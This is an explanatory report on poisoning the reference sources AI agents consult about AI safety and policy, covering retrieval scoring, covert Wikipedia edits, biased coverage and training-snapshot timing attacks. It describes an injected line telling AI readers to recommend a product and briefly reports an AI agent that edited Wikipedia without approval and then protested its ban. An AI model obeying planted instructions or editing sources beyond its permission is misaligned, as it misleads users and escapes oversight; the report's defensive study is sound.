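# Poisoning the reference sources that AI agents consult about safety and policy

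## How a reference source reaches an AI agent's answer

An AI agent is an AI system that searches, reads and acts over several steps to complete a task. When people ask agents about AI safety, law and policy, the agents often look up the answer instead of relying on what their underlying model learned in training. They consult reference sources, which are collections that readers treat as authorities, such as encyclopedias, document registries and policy databases. Poisoning a reference source means deliberately changing it so that the systems reading it give the answers the manipulator wants. The manipulator can do this without access to the AI model.

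Consider the legal question of how long an AI developer has to report a serious safety incident under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers developers of very large "frontier" models. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), gives the developer 72 hours from when it determines that a "critical safety incident" has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an authority with jurisdiction, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours.

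### From the statute to the answer

Suppose that a volunteer faithfully summarised the bill in the summer of 2025 for an invented AI policy encyclopedia. The first difficulty is that the Act has since changed. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had the same 72-hour deadline as the current law, but it sent the reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It had no 24-hour rule, and it was to take effect 90 days after becoming law. The governor negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed the bill on December 19, 2025, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one. An office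 within the Department of Financial Services will now oversee incident reporting, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The volunteer's page still gives the correct 72-hour deadline, but it omits the 24-hour rule and gives the wrong recipient and starting date.

Review may not catch this. Some sources have an editor who compares each change with the primary text, while others have a volunteer who glances at it, or no reviewer at all. Reviewers tend to look at changes, and in this case the law changed but the page didn't. They can also approve a false change that looks like routine upkeep.

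The encyclopedia then publishes the page, often in more than one form. specification.website's *Agent Readiness*, a checklist for website owners, recommends offering agents a plain Markdown copy of each documentation page, structured data that labels the facts on a page, and a file at the root of the site listing its most important content for language models. These save agents from having to extract text from a page's layout, but the operator then has to keep several copies consistent. If the operator corrects the web page and forgets the Markdown copy, an agent that reads the copy will still get the old answer, and a person who checks the web page won't see the error.

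The next step is indexing, in which a search system collects pages and prepares them for lookup. Many systems that answer from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. In a common design, the system cuts every document into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A cut can separate the 72-hour rule from the emergency exception that follows it. The index can also hold last month's copy of a page that the encyclopedia has since corrected.

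When the question arrives, the system converts it into an embedding too and scores every passage against it. A usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

score(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d that of the passage, and a score near 1 means that the two are close in meaning. The system then passes the k passages with the highest scores to the model, a method called top-k retrieval. If k is five, the model reads only five passages. The score does not measure whether a passage is true. A passage on the 2025 bill and a passage on the current statute use nearly the same words, so they will score about equally well. If old summaries take all five places, the model has no current text to compare them with.

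Researchers who study poisoning pay particular attention to this step. They call it exposure when the system retrieves planted text (the text that a manipulator, or a researcher simulating one, has added to a source) and shows it to the agent. Their usual measure of harm is the attack success rate, the share of test questions on which the system gives the answer the attacker chose. If the system would never give that answer on its own, the two quantities stand in a simple relation:

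attack success rate = P(exposure) × P(attacker's answer, given exposure)

If, hypothetically, planted text reaches the agent on 60 of 100 questions and sways it on half of those, the attack has a success rate of 30%. A researcher who gives the planted text directly to the model measures only how often the text sways the model once it gets there. The result will overstate the danger to a system in which that text would seldom rank among the top k retrieved passages.

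The model typically receives the user's question, the operator's instructions and the retrieved passages as one run of text. It has to infer that the passages are there as information, and it can end up following instructions written in them.

Finally, the model writes a summary. It may shorten the law to "72 hours" and omit the emergency rule. It may keep both deadlines but name the same office for both, although the 24-hour notice goes to an authority that depends on the nature of the incident. It may combine the bill and the statute into a law that never existed, and cite a source that supports only half of it. The user often sees only this final text, and so can't tell whether an error came from the summary or an earlier step.

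A deep-research agent writes a report with citations by repeatedly searching the web, reading pages and summarising them. The extra searches make the agent more likely to find the statute itself, but also give it more chances to come across a bad page. An early mistake can then steer later steps. For example, an agent that has read that reports go to the attorney general may well search the attorney general's website next and find material that seems to fit.

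### Reading and training

A page can also shape an answer through training. Developers train language models on very large collections of text, much of it from the web, and this text affects the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The Congressional Data Coalition, in *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2025), points out that this training reflects a fixed point in time, so a model can give a confident but outdated answer. An agent can remedy this by looking up current information.

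Poisoned text can reach an agent's answer through the model's training data or through documents the agent reads while answering. Text planted for training has no effect until a developer collects it and trains a new model on it. The effect then lasts until the developer retrains or replaces that model, and tracing a wrong answer back to one planted sentence is very hard. Text planted for an agent to read can work as soon as a search system picks it up. It stops working once an editor removes it and the stale copies expire, and while it is there an investigator can open the document and check it. The same encyclopedia article can affect answers by both routes, since developers may train on it and agents may read it live.

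For a recently amended law, what a model looks up probably matters more than what it learned in training. A model trained only on text from 2025 would tend to send the incident report to the attorney general, and looking up the current law would correct that. But because the model has learned nothing about the amendment, it has little basis for rejecting a false page about it.

### Sources built for agents

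An agent can consult a curated endpoint instead of searching the open web. A curated endpoint is a reference source that agents reach through a machine interface and whose contents someone selects. Most recent curated endpoints use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents call outside tools and data sources. The source's operator runs an MCP server that offers a list of tools, such as a search tool or one that fetches a document by its number, and the agent calls them while it works.

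MCP turned two in November 2026, with more than 2,500 contributors, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky's *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026). A year earlier it had 10,000 active servers, according to the Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). These figures cover all kinds of tools, and consulting reference sources is only one use.

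Several endpoints already give agents information on law, policy and AI safety. CourtListener is a large free database of American legal material run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Its MCP server gives agents access to millions of court decisions, federal court filings, recordings of oral arguments and judges' financial disclosures, as well as a tool for verifying citations (O'Diah, 2026, *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener's Full Functionality*). Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal now offers the same server (Whiston, 2026, *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise for Legal*).

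The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) does something similar for official federal publications. In January 2026, it opened a public preview of an MCP server for its GovInfo repository (Price, *Research Tools*, 2026). GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* describes three interfaces to the same data: a website for people, a programming interface for software, and MCP for AI. Any model that makes the same request gets the same response.

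The SaferAgenticAI server gives coding assistants a framework of AI safety criteria from Nell Watson and the Agentic AI Safety Community of Practice. Its documentation, *saferagenticai-mcp Server*, lists 238 "patterns" (guidance on putting the criteria into practice), 14 operational heuristics and 12 query tools. Agents can read the collection but cannot write to it. The maintainers make review edits in the underlying files, where a version history shows each change.

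In an older design, a chatbot draws on a chosen library of documents. *AI Safety Chatbot* (markov, 2023) introduced one such prototype, which the AISafety.info team released in December 2023. It uses a dataset of alignment literature (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and cites its sources.

Other specialist sources are primarily websites, which an agent can read like any other page. LongtermWiki covers AI risks, proposed responses, organisations and debates in more than 1,500 entries, and the pages in its *Knowledge Base* have ratings for quality and importance. The site's page about itself, Longterm Wiki, lists Ozzie Gooen as lead and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) as the organisation responsible. QURI has since announced, in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, that it will keep its key software running but start no new research.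 Staff at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology maintain ETO's *AGORA*, a registry of AI laws, standards and corporate commitments.

Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) report in *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* that MCP servers, which can connect an AI system directly to an official source, improved accuracy in retrieving federal data by 95%, though their announcement gives no baseline for the figure. The finding concerns whether an AI system retrieves what the official source holds. It assumes that the source's contents are correct, and poisoning can make that assumption false. A curated endpoint keeps strangers' web pages out of the top k results, but it makes the agent depend more heavily on whoever decides what goes in.

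### Covert edits, injected instructions and biased coverage

People can manipulate a reference source in different ways. For example, a mountain hut owner who wants more customers might target an online encyclopedia of mountain walks that anyone can edit.

The owner could increase the listed walking time to a rival hut and label the change a spelling correction. This would be a covert edit, meaning a change to an existing page that hides its purpose or its author's interest. A covert edit can also be accurate, as it would be if the owner used an anonymous account to add a true but unflattering remark about the rival. Paid and partisan editors on Wikipedia have made covert edits.

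The owner could instead leave every fact unchanged and add a line telling AI systems to recommend the hut's soup, whatever the walker has asked. This is an injected instruction, meaning text in a document that tells the model reading it what to do. A fact-checker might find no error on the page. The line takes effect at the reading step, when the model treats it as an order.

Or the owner could write 20 accurate articles about walks that pass the hut, and none about the other side of the valley. An agent looking for the best walks in the area would then retrieve mostly those articles. This is biased coverage, a slant produced by what a source includes, omits or repeats, even when every statement is true. It works mainly by filling the top k places in retrieval. Checking the articles one at a time will not reveal it.

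The categories overlap in practice, because someone can covertly edit a page to insert an instruction. They are still worth distinguishing, because a defence against one can be useless against another. For example, a filter that looks for commands in documents won't catch an edit that only changes a walking time.

### Error, advocacy and poisoning

If an agent sends a developer's incident report to the wrong office because of an error on a reference page, the damage is the same whether the page was out of date or somebody planted the error. Only the planted error counts as poisoning, because it was intentional, but intent is seldom visible in the text. The sentence naming the attorney general would read the same in both cases. An investigator has to look at the sentence's provenance, meaning the record of who wrote it, when, where it came from and how it has changed, and at what else its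 author changed.

An archive can also be slanted without anyone manipulating it. O'Diah warns CourtListener's users that court records reflect the legal system that produced them, including its historical inequities.

Open advocacy also differs from poisoning. Advocates intend to influence readers, but if a trade association publishes a paper under its own name arguing that 72 hours is too short, readers know whose argument it is and can discount it accordingly. The distinction is less clear when an organisation publishes dozens of signed pages mainly so that AI systems will pick them up. It is also less clear when an agent repeats the association's argument without naming the association, even though nobody acted in bad faith.

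Most of the poisoning that researchers and journalists have documented concerns other subjects, such as products, politics and software documentation. A well-documented attack on a source devoted to AI safety or policy would be the most direct evidence for this field. But retrieval systems score a passage about incident reporting in the same way as a passage about kettles, and models have the same trouble telling information from commands in both, so findings about those two steps should carry over fairly well.

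Findings about writing and review are less certain to carry over, because they depend on how many people watch a page and what they know. Anyone can check a legal claim, such as one about the reporting deadline, against the statute. Claims about incidents are harder to check, because the RAISE Act exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting in 2028. An agent asked whether a particular company has reported an incident will have to rely on secondary accounts, and its user will have no official report to check them against.

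## Covert edits to Wikipedia and how long they last

How long a bad edit stays on a Wikipedia page depends largely on who is watching the page. Volunteers write the articles and settle most disputes about them, while the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers. Researchers have been able to measure how long bad edits last because the site keeps a public record of almost every change.

### How volunteers check an edit

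Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, with or without an account. When an editor saves a change, the software stores the new version alongside all the earlier ones, with the time, the account and a short comment. Readers can use this revision history to compare any two versions line by line, and it can also serve as evidence of where a text came from. Another editor can undo a change in a few seconds by restoring an earlier version, which Wikipedians call a revert.

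On most Wikipedia pages, an edit goes live at once, and any checking happens afterwards. Volunteers follow a feed of recent changes, and many keep a watchlist of articles they care about. Trusted editors check new articles separately, in a process called patrol, and mark each one as legitimate or flag it as suspicious. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, found that patrollers reached 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day.

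Software catches much of the crudest vandalism. On English Wikipedia, a program called ClueBot NG scores new edits and reverts those that look almost certain to be vandalism. Its developers set the threshold so that it wrongly reverts about one good edit in a thousand, and they estimate that it then catches roughly 40% of vandalism. A lower threshold would catch more but would also revert more good-faith edits by newcomers. Other scoring models move the most suspicious edits to the top of a queue, where people decide whether to revert them.

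ClueBot NG unexpectedly went offline four times in early 2011. Geiger and Halfaker compared those periods with normal ones in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013) and found that reverts took almost twice as long without the program, although volunteers did eventually clean up.

Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can also restrict who edits a page. Semi-protection blocks edits from people who have no account or a very new one. A stricter level, which covers articles on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, requires an account at least 30 days old with 500 edits. A milder option, pending changes, hides a newcomer's edit from ordinary readers until a reviewer accepts it. Wikipedia asks reviewers to stop vandalism and other obvious problems, but does not expect them to verify every claim.

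Some editors run several accounts, known as sockpuppets, and pretend that they belong to different people. An editor who suspects this files a report listing the similarities between the accounts, and a small group of vetted volunteers can then compare technical data such as IP addresses. If the accounts match, an administrator blocks them. An investigation can show that one person controls 20 accounts without revealing who is paying that person.

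### Measured lifetimes

Kumar and colleagues studied hoax articles on English Wikipedia, which are whole articles about people, events or things that do not exist. They collected the 21,218 articles that had passed through patrol and that editors had later flagged as hoaxes and then deleted after a discussion. They measured how long each hoax survived between patrol and flagging.

| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged by then |
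|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | about 99% |

Nearly all the detection happens in the first hour. After that the rate drops so far that a hoax's age becomes a good predictor of its future. Of every 100 hoaxes, about 8 outlast the first day and 4 outlast the first month, so the chance that a hoax lasts a month, given that it has lasted a day, is

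P(lasts a month | has lasted a day) = 4 / 8 = 50%

A hoax that has lasted a day has an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. This is probably partly because editors remove the clumsy hoaxes first, which leaves the well-made ones. It may also be because patrol is the only time somebody is sure to look at the page with suspicion.

Most of the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week had few readers, with a median of three views a day. But 24 hoaxes collected more than 10,000 views each before editors caught them. Hoaxes that lasted longer tended to have fewer views per day but more views in total.

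The same arithmetic should apply to AI agents. If agents consult a page r times a day and a false statement stays on it for T days, they will encounter the statement about r × T times. If agents consult a popular page 100 times a day and an editor removes a false statement after five minutes, the expected number of encounters is about 0.3. If agents consult an obscure page three times a day and a false statement stays on it for a year, they will encounter it about 1,100 times.

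The hoax figures count only hoaxes that somebody found, so the true survival times are longer by an unknown amount. Kumar and colleagues ran an automated classifier over Wikipedia's whole history and found hoaxes that editors had missed. Most covert edits put false statements in genuine articles, and the figures leave these out because Wikipedia has no tag for a single false fact in an otherwise correct page.

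In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) later measured how quickly edits to existing articles were reverted. They examined English Wikipedia's edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reverts by phrases that editors commonly use in their comments. About half of the reverts came within five minutes and 90% within a day, but a minority took much longer and raised the average to 2.5 hours. These times are probably too short, because they were measured from the edit just before each revert, and the damage may have been older. The data also exclude edits that nobody reverted.

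### Why plausible edits survive

Crude vandalism is obvious on the page, so a patroller can remove an insult without knowing the subject, and a scoring model can learn from many thousands of past examples. To catch a plausible falsehood, somebody has to read the cited source and sometimes know the field well enough to notice what is missing.

Kumar and colleagues showed human raters pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. The raters were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They tended to trust well-formatted articles. The classifier got 86% on the same pairs, but it also used evidence from outside the article, such as how often other articles had mentioned the subject and what the author had previously edited.

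Those clues are weaker against an established editor. Most of the hoaxers in the study had registered an account for the purpose, whereas most legitimate articles came from long-standing users with many edits. A covert editor with years of ordinary contributions resembles those long-standing users. Page protection doesn't help much either, because it restricts editing according to experience, which such an editor already has.

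Formal quality marks can also mislead. Wikipedia's editors gave "good article" status to a detailed account of a war called the Bicholim conflict, and the article kept that status for about five years until an editor discovered in 2012 that the war had never happened. An agent that used quality marks to decide which pages to trust would have accepted the article as accurate.

Another advantage of small changes is that readers hardly notice them. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argues in the lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) that this makes them credible, and that they are very hard to retract once other people have repeated them. He was commenting on a case of paid editing.

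### Four campaigns

In 2015, Wikipedia volunteers broke up a paid-editing ring known as Orangemoody, named after the first account they identified. The ring looked for draft articles, mostly about businesses and artists, that Wikipedia's reviewers had turned down. Its members then posed as established editors and offered to get the articles published if the subjects paid a fee. In some cases they also asked for monthly payments to protect the article. After examining the accounts' technical data and editing patterns for several weeks, the volunteers blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles. The edits they examined ran from late April to early August, but the investigators suspected from the quality of the edits that the scheme was older.

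The edits that journalists traced to Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, were harder to recognise than Orangemoody's, which left investigators hundreds of similar promotional pages to compare. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism published the story in January 2026, and beSpacific's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (2026) carries an extract. According to the Bureau, Portland's subcontractors buried critical reporting about Qatar before the 2022 World Cup and removed evidence that a large development project funded by the Gates Foundation had failed in its mission. Often their changes were milder and might leave every sentence on the page true. For example, they placed bad press beneath a description of the client's charitable work, or replaced a critical news source with a more favourable one.

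The Bureau had evidence of edits from 2016 to 2024, and alleged that a consultancy working for Portland had made many of the earlier ones, according to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*. Wikipedia's volunteers caught part of the operation themselves. They banned a network of 26 sockpuppets on suspicion of paid editing and reverted the edits once the violations came to light, according to *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know. The journalists connected the work to a firm and its clients with the help of former employees. Those employees also said that Portland had continued the practice after an earlier exposure, but had begun to use middlemen.

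On Chinese Wikipedia, an editor called Zhemao invented a large part of medieval Russian history. From about 2012 she wrote 206 articles, and added to hundreds more, on battles, rulers and a large silver mine that never existed. She claimed to hold a doctorate in history, used extra accounts to back herself up, and cited Russian books that few of her readers could check. Other editors gave her an award for her work. The articles linked to one another, so a reader who doubted one could find apparent confirmation in another.

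In June 2022 a Chinese novelist known as Yifan became curious about the silver mine while looking for material for a book. He looked up the citations and found that they did not support the text. Zhemao then apologised and said that she was a housewife with a high school education who could read neither Russian nor English well. She had begun by filling gaps in material she didn't understand. Editors banned her accounts and deleted most of the articles, after ordinary checking had missed the fraud for ten years.

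Unlike Zhemao, the people who distorted Croatian Wikipedia were in charge of it. An outside expert commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation concluded, in an evaluation published in 2021, that a group of administrators had controlled the site from at least 2011 to 2020, deliberately distorted articles, and used their powers to block editors who objected. The distortion was nationalist and far-right, and included softened accounts of the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War.

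The campaign was public knowledge by 2013, when Croatian newspapers covered it and the country's education minister warned students not to use the site. It was hard to stop because each language edition governs itself, so complaints went to the administrators they were about. Volunteers from across the Wikimedia projects finally banned one of the leading figures in late 2020, and others lost their powers soon afterwards.

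Serbian Wikipedia is similar in size to the Croatian edition and faced similar pressures, but largely avoided capture in those years. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill compared the two in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) and attributed the difference partly to the Croatian edition relying on personal relationships instead of formal rules and admitting few people to positions of authority early on. In March 2026 the Foundation banned a group of Serbian Wikipedia users. Outside media mostly took them for ultranationalists, but The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, found that they included government supporters, government opponents and people who had done little political editing.

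### Edits that outlast a ban

Banning an editor does not repair the pages they changed. This is the central complaint of *Damage Done* (2026), a report published in October by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish advocacy organisation. In March 2025, the ADL had accused about 30 editors of coordinating to slant articles on Israel and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Wikipedia's arbitration committee, an elected panel of volunteers that rules on editors' conduct, barred six editors from the topic. Three were barred from the site altogether. According to Israel National News' *ADL* (2026), the new report finds that nobody then reviewed their work systematically.

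ADL researchers were able to assess 382 of the changes that one of the banned editors made to six prominent Wikipedia articles, including those on Israel, Hamas, Zionism and the Gaza war. In August 2026, 346 of these changes (91%) were still in place. Edelson (2026) reports the figure in *The October 7 Massacre, Hamas and the Bibas Family*, a Hebrew article for the news site ynet, and points out that it does not show that any particular edit was wrong.

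The 91% figure also lacks a baseline. If 90% of the changes that other experienced editors make to the same articles also survive, then 91% is normal and the ban made no difference. Wikipedia's rules suggest this, since they let editors revert on sight what a banned person adds in defiance of the ban but do not cancel that person's earlier work. The figure therefore supports the narrower claim that sanctions did not lead to a clean-up. Showing that the surviving text is biased would require examining the individual edits.

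The ADL describes several such edits. In November 2023, one editor removed about 24,400 characters from the article on the Gaza war, including descriptions of atrocities committed on October 7 and the sources for them. Three days after the attack, an editor had moved most of the material on Hamas's antisemitism and human rights abuses from the main article on Hamas to a separate one on criticism of the group. The main article was getting nearly a million views a day at the time, and the new one only thousands. Editors routinely split long articles, so such a move is easy to defend. It deletes no facts, but it changes what most readers see and what an agent will read if it opens only the main article.

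Other figures in the report are weaker. The ADL found 19 active accounts that it considers biased, 11 of them new to its list. It found that those 11 had made the latest edit on about 60% of the 229 articles that at least two of the accounts had worked on. A latest edit may only correct a comma, and hundreds of people may have written the rest of the page, although Israel National News calls the latest edit "effectively the page's current text". Coordination doesn't show that an edit is false either, since editors who share a cause, such as the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, also work together.

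The ADL is a party to this dispute. In 2024 Wikipedia's editors voted to rate it "generally unreliable" as a source on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, according to Jewish News' *ADL faces Wikipedia ban over reliability concerns on Israel and anti-semitism*. The ADL is also campaigning for the Foundation to verify the identity of people who edit sensitive subjects and end anonymous editing, and for AI developers to disclose when an answer relies on Wikipedia, according to The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS* (2026). On the other side, *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), by Tech for Palestine, also an advocacy group, portrays the ADL as running a pressure campaign against the Foundation and exposing editors to intimidate them.

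The Foundation rejected the ADL's March 2025 report, saying that the data did not support its conclusions. It had also criticised a 2024 report on the same theme, written for the World Jewish Congress, for "a number of unsubstantiated claims" (quoted in The Signpost, 2026). The 2024 report's author says that the Foundation has since changed its attitude and now accepts there is a problem. Jewish Insider (2025) says the Foundation has long taken a hands-off approach to content. This helps explain why a request for it to audit articles meets resistance, because the volunteers regard that as their job.

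In a second study of the banned editor, the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli research institute (INSS, 2026), mapped nearly twelve years of the account's activity, analysed selected edits in core articles, and concluded that they formed a systematic pattern of "knowledge poisoning". The study adds detail, but the institute chose which edits to examine. A more convincing test would ask reviewers to judge a random sample of the banned editor's edits, mixed with other editors' changes, without knowing who made each one. This could show whether the banned editor's work was worse than the rest, as well as whether it lasted.

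### Reverted edits that survive in a copy

Even a quick revert may come too late to keep a false statement out of AI training data. Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and AI developers train models on them. If a snapshot includes the false statement, a revert one minute later corrects only the live page.

Carlini and colleagues asked whether somebody could bring this about deliberately. Snapshots follow a public and regular procedure, so it is possible to predict roughly when each page's turn will come. The researchers made no edits to Wikipedia. They combined the records of past snapshots with the revert times described above and calculated how many articles a well-timed edit could have reached. For each article they multiplied two terms and then took the average:

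captured share = average of [P(no revert before the copy) × (1 if the edit precedes the copy, otherwise 0)]

An edit made too early is more likely to be reverted before Wikipedia is copied, and one made too late isn't included in the copy. With the best timing, 6.5% of English Wikipedia was exposed to poisoning. Across 35 other languages, the share ranged from about 1% to 25%, and it was higher than English in 22 of them.

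These figures estimate the opportunity for poisoning, and nobody is likely to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. The researchers note that edit rate limits and account blocks would stop an attempt near that scale. They also chose the best timing with hindsight. But they made cautious assumptions about when each page was copied, and earlier poisoning experiments had needed only a tiny fraction of the training data. Those experiments mostly made image models misclassify chosen pictures. Changing what a language model has learned about a law is a different task, which the snapshot study did not test.

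Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody could predict a page's turn. If a snapshot takes T hours and volunteers need an average of Δ hours to revert vandalism, the protected share of articles is about

1 − Δ / T = 1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 90%

Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any reverts that trusted editors make in the meantime. The researchers estimate that lengthening the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Neither remedy would stop edits that nobody reverts within the day, such as the Portland edits.

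Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper appeared. The paper reports no change to the snapshots. The paper's team had also found a separate attack on ten image datasets, and six of those datasets now publish the integrity checks the team recommended.

A false statement in a snapshot can also persist outside training. If a company builds a curated endpoint from that snapshot, its users will keep receiving the statement until the company loads a newer copy.

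### Text written by AI systems

All of these checks rely on a plausible edit taking some effort to write. Language models have removed most of that effort, and in March 2026 English Wikipedia's editors responded by prohibiting AI-generated text in articles. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, report two exceptions, which let editors use a model to copy-edit their own writing and to help translate an article from another language edition.

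The immediate reason was workload. More and more reports to administrators concerned language models, and editors "were being overwhelmed", according to a comment that 404 Media quoted. Editors had also found AI translations that swapped sources or added unsourced sentences. Volunteers were already short of time, and Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026) treats the number of bans as a sign of strain.

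The rule lets editors remove model-written text without first disproving it, which is the slowest part of the work. It is less clear how much the rule helps against deliberate manipulation. Someone who hides a client will not disclose using a model either, and editors often can't prove it from the text. A covert editor can also write by hand, as Zhemao did.

404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an AI agent that submitted and added to Wikipedia articles until editors banned it. Its subjects included two AI safety topics: Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, and scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. After the ban, the agent published blog posts complaining about it and maintaining that its edits cited verifiable sources. The episode shows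 that an AI system can write the pages that other AI systems consult about AI safety, but it isn't an example of poisoning, because nothing in it suggests that anyone was trying to mislead readers. On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation issued a statement about edits that AI agents had made without approval.

### Pages about AI safety and policy

Wikipedia's articles on AI safety go through the same software and patrol as its other articles, so crude vandalism there should disappear about as fast. No published study has measured how long subtler edits last on these pages, which will depend largely on the claim. A wrong legal deadline is easy to check, but a gentler description of a company's safety record, with a respectable source cited for each sentence, would resemble the Portland edits, and an editor would have to compare it with older versions to see what had been removed.

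A smaller reference source, such as a policy database that only its staff can edit, has no anonymous vandals or sockpuppets, but it also lacks Wikipedia's crowd of strangers who might, like Yifan, look up a footnote out of curiosity. If a staff member slants an entry, or a trusted contributor supplies a slanted one, the few people who run the database have to make the correction. Even with a public revision history and national press coverage, Croatian Wikipedia's users waited about seven years after that coverage began for a correction.

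## Biased coverage through selection, omission and volume

Biased coverage, in which a source misleads through what it includes, omits or repeats, can arise by accident. Suppose a registry of AI incidents lists twelve for a company called Alder and two for its rival Birch, and every entry is accurate. Alder publishes every incident, while Birch publishes only those the law requires. An agent that uses the registry to compare the companies' safety records will probably favour Birch.

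Someone who wanted to mislead could get the same result by adding true entries about Alder or leaving out entries about Birch. Omissions are especially hard to notice, because a fact-checker can look up each statement on a page but has no list of what should be there.

Volume affects the search step. Suppose that a campaign has published m passages supporting one view of a bill, that n other passages on the bill exist, and that all of them match the user's question about equally well. If the system passes k passages to the model, the number it should expect to come from the campaign is

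expected campaign passages = k × m / (m + n)

With 40 campaign passages, 10 others and k = 5, the model will read four campaign passages on average. With 1,000 others, the average falls to about 0.2, so the model will read a campaign passage in roughly one search in five. Real search systems remove some duplicates and consider a site's reputation, which makes flooding harder than the formula suggests. But the same 40 passages will have far more effect on a subject if little else has been written about it. Researchers call such a gap in credible coverage a data void.

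### Accurate edits by animal advocates

Pro-Animal Wikipedians is a volunteer group that adds accurate material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles about other subjects, such as McDonald's, the American senator Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank. It has made 125 such edits across about 115 articles. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) used three methods to test whether this kind of text affects language models trained on it.

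One method, TrackStar, compares gradients, which are the directions in which training would adjust a model's parameters to make it better at predicting a given text. If a document's gradient and a question's gradient point the same way, training on the document would probably change how the model handles the question. The researchers paired 36 of the edits with 36 other sections from the same articles, so that differences in subject or popularity would not distort the comparison. They scored these 72 texts against 170 questions using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Eighty questions were about animal welfare, such as a supermarket's welfare policy, and 90 were about other facts, such as how many shops the supermarket has.

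On the animal welfare questions, the group's edits made up 68% of the five most influential texts, 66.6% of the top ten and 63.7% of the top fifteen. Chance would give 50%, which is about what the researchers found on the other questions.

MAGIC, another method, estimates how a model's predictions would change if one document had been missing from its training. The researchers further trained an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 118 texts from the group and 118 unrelated Wikipedia articles, repeating this five times with the documents in a different order each time. In every run, the ten documents with the most influence on the animal welfare questions all came from the group. On the other questions, about five of the top ten did.

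Finally, the researchers trained one copy of the small model on the animal welfare text and another on the unrelated text, and measured how well each predicted both. They used perplexity, which for a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it) )

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8.4 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 8.4 equally likely tokens.

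| Model | Perplexity on animal welfare text | Perplexity on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on animal welfare text | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on unrelated text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The perplexity result is the least informative, because the researchers tested each model on the same text it had trained on, and training on a text nearly always makes that text easier to predict. The MAGIC result isn't surprising either, since the other articles in the comparison were all on unrelated subjects. TrackStar provides better evidence because both texts in each pair came from the same article. But it shows only that text about animal welfare affects how a model handles animal welfare, not that selected facts produce slanted answers. Researchers could test for slant by training one model on the edited articles and another on the same articles without the edits, then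 comparing the answers users get. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction, not a chatbot's responses in conversation. They also didn't test agents that read the live pages.

They nevertheless extrapolate from their results that the edits have already shaped how the leading models handle animal welfare. They reason that a leading model's much larger training set might dilute the effect 15 to 30 times, but that the real dilution is only two to five times. This is partly because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and partly because the same facts appear in news coverage and company statements. Yet half of the documents in the MAGIC experiment came from the group, compared with a minute share of a leading model's training data. The news coverage also weakens their argument, because a Wikipedia edit about a supermarket's egg policy adds less if a model can learn about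 the policy from a dozen newspapers.

### Where advocacy ends

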